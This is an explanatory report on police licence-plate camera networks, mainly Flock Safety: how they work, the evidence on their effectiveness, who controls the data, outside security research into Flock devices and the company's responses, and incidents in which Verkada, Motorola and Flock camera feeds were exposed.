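# Police licence-plate cameras: how outsiders examine their software, and who answers for their use

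## How a plate-reading camera network works and who controls it

A plate reader is a camera system that photographs passing vehicles and turns their licence plates into searchable text. Police in the United States usually call it an automated licence plate reader (ALPR), and in Britain it is commonly called automatic number plate recognition (ANPR). *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, traces the technology to Britain in the mid-1970s, where it was first used to help investigate terrorism. American public safety agencies now use it widely. The leading vendor is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017.

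The simplest kind of plate reader checks each plate against a list of wanted vehicles and discards the reading if nothing matches. Flock's network keeps the reading either way, as the American Civil Liberties Union of Indiana stressed in its criticism of the company. Police can therefore look up where a car was on days when nobody suspected its driver of anything. These stored readings account for much of the benefit police see in the system and many of the objections to it.

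### One car, from the roadside to the search

In a customer FAQ, Flock Safety (2025) described its Falcon camera as solar-powered and motion-activated, with a mobile-phone connection instead of cables. When a car passes a Flock camera, its movement triggers a burst of six to twelve frames, according to Jalopnik's *How Do Flock Cameras Work?* After taking apart an older Flock camera, CEHRP (2022) concluded that its motion sensor would probably also respond to people and bicycles.

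Machine vision software, which finds and classifies things in images, then locates the plate and crops a close-up from the wider frame. Under Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025), the finished record includes an image of the plate, an image of the vehicle, the plate number and state, the date, the time and the camera's location. The camera holds this material briefly, then sends it encrypted to Amazon's government cloud, where Flock stores it.

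The software reads a plate by converting a picture of its characters into text. In *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, an article for Flock, Lieberman (2026) put the accuracy of that conversion at over 96 per cent and the accuracy of identifying the issuing state at over 97 per cent. Lighting, weather, speed and the condition of the plate all affect the result. Flock says it withholds low-confidence readings, and it tells users to check the picture before they act.

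The software also describes the car's traits, which Flock calls the vehicle fingerprint. Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025) defines the fingerprint as including type, make, colour, state of registration, missing or covered plates, bumper stickers, decals, roof racks and bike racks. The company's answers to customers add damage and after-market alterations. An officer can use these traits to look for a car when the only witness remembers a dark SUV with a dent in the door.

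The record does not contain the driver's name or address, and Flock states that its plate readers have no face recognition, which is software that matches a face to a named individual. Flock does sell search tools that use person detection, which registers that a human is in the image without identifying them. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* found the company advertising searches such as "woman with red handbag". Leaving the driver's name out of the record gives limited protection, because police can look up a plate's registered owner elsewhere.

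A hot list is a list of wanted plates that triggers an alert when a camera reads one of them. The most important comes from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database of stolen vehicles, warrants and missing people. In its 2025 answers, Flock said the list is updated at least every 24 hours. Stanley (2022) pointed out in *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*, a paper for the ACLU, that any such delay means police can receive an alert for a plate that has already come off the list. Customers can also create their own lists. A Flock handout to one city included sample alerts for a stolen vehicle and an abducted child, and another headed "Suspended Student Entered Campus".

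If the grey saloon is on no list, nothing visible happens, but its record stays on the server until the vendor deletes it at the end of the retention period, which has been 30 days by default. Until then, an officer can find the car by full or partial plate, description, place or time window. A network search covers other agencies' cameras as well as the officer's own agency's. The search log, or audit log, records the username, date and time, stated purpose, and plate or description entered for each query.

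### What runs on the camera and what runs on the server

According to Flock's handout to the city, cloud servers read the plates and analyse the vehicles, while the camera does little more than send pictures. Stanley's paper describes a larger role for the camera, whose software watches the scene continuously and transmits only when something significant appears. The two accounts are compatible, since the camera can find a vehicle and crop the image before a server reads the characters. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes the devices as small computers running a modified version of Android, the operating system common on phones. Such a computer can detect vehicles, plates and people by itself.

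Checking a plate against a hot list can happen on the camera or on the vendor's servers. A search across thousands of cameras needs a central database, so it has to run on the servers. The vendor can also move other steps between the cameras and the servers, because its 2025 licence lets it upgrade the platform whenever it judges an upgrade useful. Where a step runs affects how much outsiders can learn about it. Software on a camera can leave traces that an outsider may study, as happened with a camera stolen from a roadside in 2026, while processing on a server is hidden from almost everyone, including the city that pays for it.

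### The size of the network

Flock says it had more than 120,000 cameras as of August 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*. *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against the cameras, gives a slightly lower figure of 115,062 for September, based on cameras that volunteers saw and logged on the street. A small gap of about 5,000 is expected, since volunteers will miss some cameras. Both figures are more credible because the company and a group opposed to its cameras agree so closely. The volunteers logged 142,848 plate readers of all brands, so by their count Flock has about four in five of the plate readers in the country.

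Counts of places vary much more. Gioino (2026) reports cameras in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, a Fortune profile, while BGR reports more than 12,000 communities. A "community" may be a city, a county, a homeowners' association or a shopping centre, which could explain much of the difference. Police use is better documented. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025.

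The ACLU of Indiana cites a company figure of more than 20 billion plate scans a month, which works out to about 5,500 a day for each of 120,000 cameras. Oakland, California, has a similar rate. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reported that the city's 293 plate readers made over 638 million reads in 2025, which works out to about 6,000 a day each. Very few of the Oakland reads pointed to a crime, and most of those that did were alerts for stolen plates.

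Flock has two main rivals. Motorola Solutions bought an older plate-reader company, Vigilant Solutions, and runs its own nationwide database. Axon, best known for police body cameras, once partnered with Flock to fit plate readers to patrol cars and now competes with it for city contracts, including Denver's.

Gioino cites a count of 82 Flock contracts terminated between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months, although Langley, the chief executive, said new customers outnumber departing ones by ten to one. On 2 December the company announced 391 job cuts, about 28 per cent of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). Plate readers are a shrinking part of its new business, and more than half of new revenue comes from other products, including video cameras, gunshot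 detectors and drones.

### The case for the cameras

Supporters can point to cases in which stored records led police to a suspect. After a gunman killed two people and wounded eight at Brown University in December 2025, investigators had only a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Gioino recounts how Providence police searched the records of more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed them 14 times since 1 December. The pictures showed the plate number, which led police to a rental company, and within a week they had traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire. The car wasn't on any list when it passed the cameras, so a system that discarded unmatched plates would have kept no record of it.

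Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimated from a survey of 700 law enforcement agencies that the company's technology supported more than 1 million investigations in 2025, assisted in 20 per cent of solved cases where agencies use it, and helped to find more than 10,000 missing people. These figures come from the vendor and its customers, and they include assistance whether or not the cameras were necessary. An officer who runs a plate in a case that a witness later solves, for example, may still report that the cameras helped. The survey is therefore good evidence that police use the system constantly, but weaker evidence of how many crimes would have gone unsolved without it.

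In an earlier study, Flock claimed to help solve 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. According to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, Flock employees carried out the study with oversight from two academic researchers, one of whom later questioned its methods.

Independent evidence is thinner and mixed. Mourtgos and Adams, in a 2026 working paper on plate readers and vehicle theft, found that thefts fell by 11 per cent after Flock cameras went live. Flock Safety publicised the result and said it had no part in designing the study. Vehicle theft is the crime plate readers would be most expected to reduce, because hot lists are meant to flag stolen cars. But thefts were also falling nationwide at the time, a decline the National Insurance Crime Bureau called historic, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well the study separated the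 cameras' effect from the general trend.

Evidence from Atlanta, Flock's home city, points the other way. The city has more than 5,000 of the cameras, and their number grew eightfold between 2021 and 2025. The local newsroom Atlanta Community Press Collective compared that growth with the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police count as solved. It found no sign of the improvement that Flock had said more cameras would bring, according to Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*. One city's totals cannot settle the question either, because staffing, reporting habits and the mix of crimes also affect the clearance rate. On present evidence, the cameras plainly help in some individual cases and probably reduce car theft somewhat, but it is still unclear whether they raise the overall share of crimes solved.

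### Who pays, who runs it and who searches

Cities subscribe to plate readers under a service contract. When the sheriff's department of Riverside County, California, asked to buy from Flock Safety in 2021, the flat annual fee covered the cameras, poles, solar panels, mobile connection, maintenance, software, 30 days of storage and an unlimited number of users. Under Flock's 2025 licence, the company keeps the software and removes its hardware when a contract ends. A 2026 Flock police contract also allows customers to use the software with devices they already have.

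Flock sells cameras to private customers as well as police. Four years after the company began, homeowners' associations still made up more than 40 per cent of its business. Private customers' cameras also check plates against the police lists and alert law enforcement to a match. Langley once said that Flock regards the police department as its "actual end-user" even when a neighbourhood or a shopping mall pays for the camera.

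Customers formally own their data, but the vendor, Flock, keeps considerable power over it. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* tells residents that the police department owns everything its cameras store, that officers must document a justification for every search, and that the department conducts regular audits. Under the 2025 licence, Flock may remove identifying details from customer data and use the result indefinitely to train its software. Stanley reviewed the February 2026 terms and found that they gave Flock the "exclusive right" to control how and when customers get access to their own data, and that they no longer included a flat promise not to sell the data. Flock restored the promise in August. In *Building on Trust*, Haley (2026), the company's chief legal officer, explained the revision, saying that Flock had never sold customer data and had also dropped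 a clause allowing it to disclose data at a government agency's request in an emergency. Haley listed no change to the clause on access, and the revision does not alter individually negotiated contracts.

Those separate contracts can differ sharply from the standard terms. The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department found one that lets Flock keep all data for five years, about 60 times the usual period. Gioino's article gives equal prominence to another clause from the audit, which lets Flock use "the foregoing for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion". The 2025 licence uses nearly the same words to refer to Flock's own software, not footage. If the Los Angeles agreement does the same, that clause does not cover footage, and only the five-year term is significant.

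The customer also chooses how long to keep records and which other agencies may search its cameras. In August 2026 Flock began recommending that customers keep records for seven days instead of 30, with a way to preserve those needed for active cases, and made its misuse-detection tool mandatory. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the shorter period was "just a recommendation". A short limit also may not bind an outside agency that has already copied the records. Security Management, a trade magazine, judged that many of the August changes would work only if customers enforced them.

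Because control is split in this way, it is hard to establish who is responsible for any particular search. This is the accountability gap. An agency's administrators and Flock can both consult the log, but the driver is not notified. A city can switch off sharing, and since August Flock has been able to suspend a user on reasonable suspicion of misuse. Judges are seldom involved because officers have rarely needed a warrant, although a court in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, has now ruled on whether they do. Flock's licence makes the customer responsible for everything its users do. Langley takes the same position in public, saying that local communities set the rules and the company supplies the tools.

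### Where an outsider can look

Cities cannot easily check the technology themselves. The licence forbids customers from reverse-engineering the software, and it treats non-public information about the product's performance as confidential, except where public-records law requires disclosure. Much of what the public knows has come instead from researchers, reporters and residents, who have found several ways to examine the technology.

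Outsiders can examine a camera's firmware, the operating system and built-in programs stored on it, which can show which functions the maker included and how well it protected them. The apps that officers install on their phones can show similar things from the user's side. Web pages are another source, because a site has to send code to the browser before it can display anything, and that code may contain references to features the company has never announced. Some cameras and control panels are also reachable over the internet because they were set up incorrectly, and an outsider who connects to one may see what an operator sees.

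Examining the first three usually involves reverse engineering, working out what software does from the finished product without the maker's source code or documents. A researcher can read the code in the product or watch it run. Reading the code covers the whole program, including functions that nobody has switched on, so it shows what the product could do more reliably than what it does. Watching the program run, and recording the files it writes and the data it sends, gives direct evidence of its behaviour, but only for that version under those conditions. Neither method shows what happens on the vendor's servers after the upload.

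Public records supply some of that missing information. Contracts show who agreed to what, and search logs show who searched, when, and for what stated reason, though an officer can type a vague or false one. EFF built its collection of 12 million searches from such logs. A city can also study its own logs. Woodburn, Oregon, counted its police department's searches and reviewed police reports for its *Flock Impact Assessment 2026* (2026).

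Researchers who find a security flaw must decide when to publish it. Under coordinated disclosure, they report the flaw to the maker first and go public after the maker has had time to fix it. The flaw may then receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws, often with a severity score from 0 to 10. Customers can use the entry to ask the vendor whether their own cameras are affected.

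## Jon Gaines's examination of Flock devices in 2025 and the company's reply

Coordinated disclosure requires researchers to have access to the product, and Flock has not made that easy. In March 2024 the ACLU complained that the company had refused to let IPVM, an outlet that tests security technology, obtain one of its plate readers, although IPVM had tested those of all its major competitors. Jon Gaines, a security researcher who publishes as "GainSec", instead examined devices bought second-hand. *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (Gaines, 2025) covers plate readers, gunshot detectors, the compute boxes that run AI processing for them, and the Android apps installed on this equipment.

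Second-hand devices are imperfect evidence because they may differ from the ones on the street. The technologist Benn Jordan, who repeated parts of the work on several devices for a YouTube video, acknowledged this on camera. Flock later emphasised the point.

### From the first report to the white paper

Castaldo (2026), in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, gives the company's account of the first contact. Castaldo became Flock's chief information security officer at the end of 2025. He writes that a researcher, evidently Gaines, emailed the company in March 2025 instead of using its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. According to the post, Flock offered to review the findings anyway, and the researcher declined to join the programme. Gaines said in Jordan's video that the offer came with a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who signs one may have to stay silent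 even if the company fixes nothing, which removes the deadline that pressures companies to act under coordinated disclosure.

Flock disclosed the flaws publicly before Gaines did, in *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), dated 5 May. The alert listed four kinds of flaw: an open debugging interface, passwords written into the software, connection details also written into the software, and code stored without encryption. The company called the flaws "not material" and saw no need to fix devices already in use, though it promised remote updates and better factory settings. Gaines complained that the alert came about a month and a half before his three-month deadline, with no warning and no mention of him.

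Gaines published his own account on 19 June, and the first CVE entries appeared on 27 June. Entries on the compute box and the apps followed in September and October. The white paper of 5 November brought the results together and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Six days later, in version 1.2, Gaines raised the total to 51 findings and added a checklist for defenders.

Jordan's video, *We Hacked Flock Safety Cameras in under 30 Seconds*, came out the same month. It demonstrated six of the problems and brought a technical paper to a wide audience.

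### What he found

Some of the problems Gaines reported were in the operating system, which he identified as Android Things 8.1, a version of Android for small devices that Google stopped supporting in 2021. People keep finding flaws in software after its maker stops issuing updates, and those flaws remain unless someone else fixes them. Castaldo replied that Flock has never used Android Things. He said the cameras run a custom version of Android from the chipmaker Qualcomm, and that Flock's engineers write the missing security fixes themselves.

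van Pelt, in *Trust Me, Bro*, a point-by-point rebuttal on the critical website Have I Been Flocked, called the distinction irrelevant, because Qualcomm's last security update for the chip in question dates from late 2020. He also doubted that Flock could repair the parts of the system that Qualcomm keeps closed. Flock could in principle maintain old software well, but outsiders have no list of its fixes to check.

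Other findings concerned secrets stored in apps. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59405* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an app on the plate readers and compute boxes that contained a readable key to an outside monitoring service. vuln.today's *Flock Safety* lists a login secret and a cryptographic key that Flock had left in other apps. Such a secret is riskier than one officer's password because every device with the same version of the app is likely to carry it. A person who studies one device may therefore learn something that works on many, and the company has to replace the secret everywhere at once. The entries do not establish what data, if any, these secrets would have given access to.

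A third problem was weak protection of stored data. The plate readers kept their program code unencrypted, which makes it easier to search for further weaknesses. The stored images matter more to the public. Flock's May 2025 alert assured customers that even someone in possession of a camera could not get at its footage, because the device holds it so briefly. Gaines and Jordan reported finding images more than seven days old, including some taken in the factory. In September 2026, Castaldo conceded part of the point, writing that people who obtained older cameras had been able to reach a limited number of images on them. Flock's assurance was therefore wrong for those models. The risk was also a practical one, since outsiders later studied the contents of a camera stolen from a roadside in 2026.

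Gaines also found that Flock had left open maintenance functions, which engineers use to inspect and repair a device and manufacturers normally lock before shipping. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47822* (2025) records poor access control on the plate readers' debugging interface. According to GCVE's *GHSA-7G8X-J62M-326M* (2025), the compute box shipped with Secure Boot switched off, so it did not check that only the maker's software could start. An outsider who reaches such a function has nearly the same access as an engineer and could replace the device's software. Jordan pointed out that if someone could alter a camera's pictures unnoticed, a defendant could question in court whether they are reliable evidence. Neither he nor Gaines reported a case in which that had happened.

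### How many CVEs, and how serious

Published counts of the CVEs differ. Gaines's paper lists 22 as assigned, and version 1.2 lists another eight as pending. The other 21 of the 51 findings have no CVE number assigned or pending. *flocksafety Vulnerabilities*, a page that tracks the public catalogue, showed 15 published records in June 2026.

The counts can both be right. A city could look up 15 flaws, but some of the 22 numbers may still lack a public entry, or a tracker may have filed them under another heading. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the catalogue, reserves a number before it publishes the entry. It reserved the number for one plate-reader flaw on 10 May 2025 and published the entry seven weeks later.

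The 0-to-10 severity score is based on judgements about how close an attacker has to get, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires a login, and how much it could reveal, alter or disable. Two Flock entries have widely different scores.

| | Code stored unencrypted on plate readers | Flaw in one of Flock's Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 (MITRE) | 9.8 (National Vulnerability Database) |
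| Where the attacker must be | At the device | Anywhere that can reach it over a network, including the internet |
| Difficulty | High | Low |
| Login needed | No | No |
| Possible harm | Limited exposure of information | High for secrecy, accuracy and availability |

The low score comes from GCVE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025) and the high one from vuln.today's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025). Neither flaw requires a password to exploit. The scores differ mostly because an attacker has to be at the camera to exploit the first flaw and can do little damage with it, whereas the second is rated as letting an attacker take full control of the device remotely.

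Scorers also disagree with one another. The National Vulnerability Database, which the US government runs, judged the first flaw easier to exploit than MITRE did and gave it 2.4. A tracker's *Product Detail* page lists the second at 6.5, which is medium rather than critical. For a password written into the gunshot detectors, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47818* (2025) shows a score of 2.2 in June, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-47818* (2025) gives the National Vulnerability Database's later score of 4.6.

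The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, which a severity score does not measure. Its estimate was about 0.15 per cent for the flaw scored 2.0 for severity, and about 0.1 per cent for the cryptographic key left in an app, which also scored 9.8. By June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited included none of Flock's. The severity score also assumes that an attacker can reach the network. Flock's cameras normally use private mobile connections, which should keep strangers out, but 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* documented that strangers could reach some of the company's Condor video cameras in 2025.

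### The dispute over what the findings meant

Flock answered the white paper within a day. Flock Safety (2025) said that exploiting the flaws would take physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware", that customers did not need to take any action, and that it would continue making fixes. In a March 2026 post, Castaldo accepted that the findings were legitimate but rated all of them low in severity, with a risk to customers "near zero".

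The need for physical access is a real obstacle, and the catalogue confirms that need for the flaws in the first batch whose ratings are public. But it is a weaker defence for equipment left unattended beside public roads than for a server in a locked room. It also does not apply to every finding, since the National Vulnerability Database rated at least one app flaw as open to attack over a network. Nor does "low" match the public scores. A low score on the standard scale is below 4, but the plate readers' debugging interface received 6.4, the monitoring key 7.5 and the cryptographic key 9.8. Castaldo may have meant only the findings that Gaines sent in March, or he may have used Flock's own scale. His post does not specify a scale, as van Pelt complained.

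Castaldo also wrote that Flock's staff had already discovered all the findings and had either fixed them or scheduled fixes for 2025. This seems to conflict with the company's own alert of May 2025, which said that the security team "was recently alerted" to the flaws and had analysed them "upon notification". That wording suggests that Flock learned of them from outside. According to Have I Been Flocked's *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, Gaines's paper stated that Flock had not confirmed whether it had fixed, or planned to fix, any of the reported issues. Van Pelt asked Flock for a dated list of repairs, which could have settled the matter.

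The company has a better argument about updates. Castaldo said that the camera had never gone to a customer or been properly configured. Any camera that registers with Flock's cloud downloads updates automatically, but this one had not because the researcher kept it offline. Castaldo wrote that most of the findings would otherwise have been moot. Van Pelt granted that this was fair in isolation. A researcher has good reason to keep a device away from the maker's servers, but testing it that way examines old software and cannot show what a fully updated camera in use was running in November 2025.

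Van Pelt was wrong to claim that Flock disclosed nothing before November 2025. The May alert was public, and the CVE entry for the unencrypted code, last updated in September, links to it. His narrower complaint, that Flock did not notify customers directly, has more support. Iowa's Department of Public Safety, a Flock customer, confirmed that it had received no notice from the company, and a police department is unlikely to watch a vendor's blog for security warnings. Van Pelt also pointed out that Castaldo had misquoted the video. Castaldo said its makers claimed to have "hacked 80,000 Flock cameras", but Jordan had said that more than 80,000 cameras exist and that his group "got some" and hacked those.

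### The outside test of 2026

Better evidence came from a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems. Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox, which worked from 12 January to 27 March 2026 with access to all of Flock's source code. It tested cameras, gunshot detectors, the compute box, mobile apps, police software and the cloud. Bishop Fox could look far deeper than Gaines, who had only the finished products.

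Castaldo (2026) outlined the results that September in *Flock Security Testing 2026*. Bishop Fox had found 36 issues. By then Flock had fixed 24 of them, including both critical issues and all seven high-severity ones, and the testers had confirmed the repairs. However, the outline's breakdown by severity accounts for only 28 issues and describes 25 of them as fixed, which does not match these totals. Customers can download the full report, but the public has only Castaldo's outline, which does not identify the products with the critical flaws.

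The test supported Gaines on two points. The testers reported that first-generation Falcon cameras run Android 8.1, which Castaldo acknowledged as the same general issue that an independent researcher had raised in 2025. Flock considered replacing the hardware but decided to keep writing its own patches, so the finding remains open. The second point concerned the images stored on older plate readers. Flock responded by introducing Secure Boot, in which each stage of the start-up checks the digital signature of the next, so that altered software does not run. Castaldo described this change as a fix for a publicly reported vulnerability. At least one published flaw therefore remained unfixed after 2025, although he had said earlier that Flock would finish the repairs that year.

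Van Pelt questioned the testers' independence because Will Lin, who founded a group called Security Tinkerers with Castaldo, sits on Bishop Fox's board. Flock could have disclosed that connection more openly. Even so, a firm trying to flatter its client would be unlikely to report two critical flaws and seven high-severity ones. In March, Castaldo had cited a check by the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office that found no issues in Flock's plate readers. The contrast suggests that a clean result depends as much on how hard the testers looked as on the product.

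### What the law allows

Castaldo's most serious accusation was that the researcher had "illicitly acquired" the camera. The accusation matters legally because of two federal laws. One is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which generally prohibits people from breaking the digital locks that protect software, even on a device they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and since 2015 there has been one for good-faith security research. It covers testing done solely to find or correct flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm to the public, with the results used mainly to improve security. The device must be lawfully acquired, or the researcher must have the permission of the system's owner.

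The second law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. For decades researchers feared that its broad wording could be used against them. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases in which the evidence shows good-faith security research, which it defined in much the same terms as the copyright exemption. The policy does not protect a person who finds flaws to extort the maker. It is only an instruction to federal prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing under the Act.

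Whether Gaines owned his devices depends on how they came onto the market. Van Pelt argued that there is nothing illegal about buying hardware, and Jordan said that to the best of his knowledge all the equipment in the video was legally acquired. An honest purchase is usually a sound defence against a criminal charge, but it may not make the buyer the owner. Flock leases its cameras and keeps title to them, and under American law a buyer generally cannot get good title from a thief, even by buying in good faith. If Flock or a contractor had thrown a camera out or sold it as surplus, the buyer could own it. Castaldo doesn't explain in his post how a device that never reached a customer left Flock's possession, so his accusation remains unproven.

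Researchers face much less legal risk when they take apart a purchased device on a bench than when they connect to a live camera or to the company's servers. Device research of this kind therefore leaves the cloud largely unexamined. Jordan said he had never knowingly accessed any Flock server or service.

### Stolen passwords and the letter to the Federal Trade Commission

An intruder with a working police login doesn't need a camera or any knowledge of hardware. On 3 November 2025, two days before the white paper, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to investigate how Flock protects its accounts (Wyden, 2025).

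They complained that Flock offered but did not require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides the password. Flock had confirmed this to Congress in October. The company said that about 3 per cent of its law enforcement customers went without it, which would be roughly 150 of the 5,000 police departments counted in the letter. Even that small share matters because about three-quarters of Flock's police customers had joined its national lookup tool, so a single stolen login could open records from much of the country.

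Congressional staff searched a public database of accounts compromised by infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords, and found at least 35 Flock customer accounts. 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* reported finding such logins too. Jordan gave the lawmakers a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum that appeared to offer Flock accounts for sale. None of this proves that a criminal searched the system, because some passwords may have been out of date and some accounts may have required a second check at login.

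There is firmer evidence of misuse by officials. A Drug Enforcement Administration officer ran several searches through the account of a police detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. The detective confirmed that members of their joint task force commonly used his login. A search log records the account rather than the person using it, so the federal searches would have appeared as the detective's. The department turned on multi-factor authentication only after a reporter identified the password sharing.

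The letter argued that Flock's policy was probably an unfair practice under the FTC Act. It cited four earlier cases, against Uber, Chegg, Drizly and Blackbaud, in which the commission had treated a failure to require multi-factor authentication as unfair. It also cited a California statute that requires operators of plate readers to maintain reasonable security. Both arguments make the vendor responsible for security, whereas Flock's licence makes each customer responsible for what its users do.

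## Video feeds that outsiders could watch: Verkada, Motorola and Flock

In August 2024, before it received the letter about Flock, the FTC announced a settlement with Verkada, a California firm that sells internet-connected security cameras to thousands of customers, including schools and hospitals. According to the FTC, an intruder gained access to more than 150,000 live Verkada cameras in March 2021 and could watch patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. Bloomberg Law's *Verkada Settles FTC Probe of Hack Exposing Tesla, Hospitals* (2024) also lists companies, police departments, prisons and schools among the places where cameras were exposed. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) specifies elementary schools.

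### Verkada's support account

The security company Duo reported that the intruder got into a Verkada customer-support account with administrative privileges, then exploited a flaw in the support server to gain a higher level of access. Besides video, the intruder could allegedly reach audio recordings, floorplans and customers' wi-fi credentials, according to Hunton's *FTC Announces Proposed Settlement with Security Camera Firm*.

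The intruder could have opened 150,000 cameras. Verkada said it had no evidence that the intruder opened more than a subset of the cameras belonging to 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. The company had 6,000 customers, SecurityWeek reported. The count of 97 customers is closer to the known harm, but it depends on Verkada's ability to trace an intruder. In an earlier breach, in 2020, Verkada missed the intruder, and Amazon's cloud security team spotted the compromised server two weeks later.

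The government alleged that Verkada had failed to require strong passwords, encrypt customer data adequately or secure its network, while advertising "best-in-class data security tools". Because Verkada settled, no court ruled on those allegations. The order required a comprehensive security programme and, according to the Justice Department, regular assessments by outsiders. Verkada also agreed to pay a $2.95 million penalty for unlawful marketing emails, but the settlement included no fine for the exposure of patients. It came more than three years after the breach.

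### Motorola's open plate readers

Outsiders could watch video from some Motorola plate readers without breaking in. 404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool* describes how Matt Brown, a security researcher, bought a Motorola Reaper HD on eBay and found that anyone on the same network could view its video without logging in. Brown then looked for cameras connected to the open internet instead of a private network, and in January 2025 the public learned that there were many.

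The cameras sent out colour and infrared video of the street, along with the data their software had extracted from it. Will Freeman, a privacy advocate who maps plate readers, wrote a program to demonstrate the risk. It turned the open data from a camera near Chicago into a spreadsheet of passing cars, with each one's make, model, colour, plate and time. By then, people had found roughly 170 such streams. Freeman pointed out that ten well-placed cameras in one city would be enough to follow people's regular movements. An outsider would not have to watch the video, because the camera had already converted it into searchable text.

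Motorola Solutions replied that the Reaper HD was an old model, which it had stopped selling in June 2022, and that the cameras were safe in their recommended configuration. It said some customers had changed their network settings and that it was helping restore the recommended ones. This plausibly explains how particular cameras became accessible from the internet, but the customers' mistakes exposed video only because the camera did not require a password for viewing, a design for which Motorola was responsible. The company promised "additional security hardening" in its next firmware update.

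According to 404 Media, EFF and researchers at the University of Arizona had already found hundreds of exposed plate-reader streams in 2015. Brown expected that Motorola and the police could take the open cameras offline, but warned that anyone who got into a customer's private network could still see the data.

### How reporters confirmed the Condor exposure

The cameras Jordan found next were already filming the public, so Flock could not dismiss them as unrepresentative second-hand devices. They were Condors, which are video cameras, not plate readers. A contract with the City of Everett, Washington, defines them as pan, tilt, zoom or fixed cameras with optional live streaming.

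In December 2025, 404 Media reported that at least 60 Condors around the country were streaming to the open internet without a login. Jordan had discovered the exposure and told Gaines about it. They found many of the cameras through a search engine for internet-connected devices, which researchers regularly use to find poorly secured equipment. Anyone who reached a camera could watch it live, download 30 days of recordings, change settings, read log files and run diagnostics.

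Later counts are slightly higher. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) gives a figure of 67, though it wrongly dates the discovery to January 2026. Engadget put the total at 70 or more, many of them Condors. All these figures are minimums, because a search from outside finds only the cameras the searcher recognises.

Jason Koebler, a 404 Media reporter, tested the claim in person. He drove to Bakersfield, California, stood in front of a camera mounted above a traffic signal, and waved while watching himself on his phone. Colleagues hundreds of miles away saw him on the same stream. The test showed that the picture was live, came from that camera, and could be watched without an account. Koebler checked two cameras in Bakersfield, and Jordan filmed himself in front of several more along a bike path in Brookhaven, Georgia.

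Koebler also obtained Flock's contracts with cities for Condor cameras and linked a handful of the exposed streams to towns by working out where the cameras stood. The contracts show which cities ordered Condors, but not which streams came from their cameras. Most of the 60 cameras still had no publicly identified customer. Flock would not say whether any were in North Texas, according to Dallas Observer's *Surveillance Company Used by Local Police Agencies Exposed for Security Flaw*, although Dallas police said they did not use that type. In Florida, WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach* reported that Vero Beach police denied being affected and that every other municipality it asked declined to answer.

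### What the cameras did on screen

The open streams gave outsiders a rare view of Flock's video cameras at work. 404 Media's reporters watched one Condor camera zoom in on a woman walking her dog in suburban Atlanta and another follow a man through a Bakersfield car park. In Brookhaven, a camera zoomed in on a rollerblader and tracked him as he passed. Minutes later, he appeared on another exposed camera further along the path. When he stopped beneath one of the cameras, the picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone.

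The reporters also saw children on swings at a playground, and Jordan said some of the children he saw were unattended. 404 Media did not say whether the camera zoomed in on the children or followed them, as it did with the adults.

Flock Safety's *New AI Video Analytics Features* (2024) describes a function, Guardian Mode, that would produce this behaviour. It detects people and vehicles, zooms in and captures detailed images when no operator is present. According to other marketing material that 404 Media reviewed, Condors could zoom in on people's faces, or an operator could steer them. Automatic following is the more likely explanation, because the movements match the advertised function and the reporters saw them on several cameras, but a viewer of the stream cannot always tell whether software or an operator is moving the camera.

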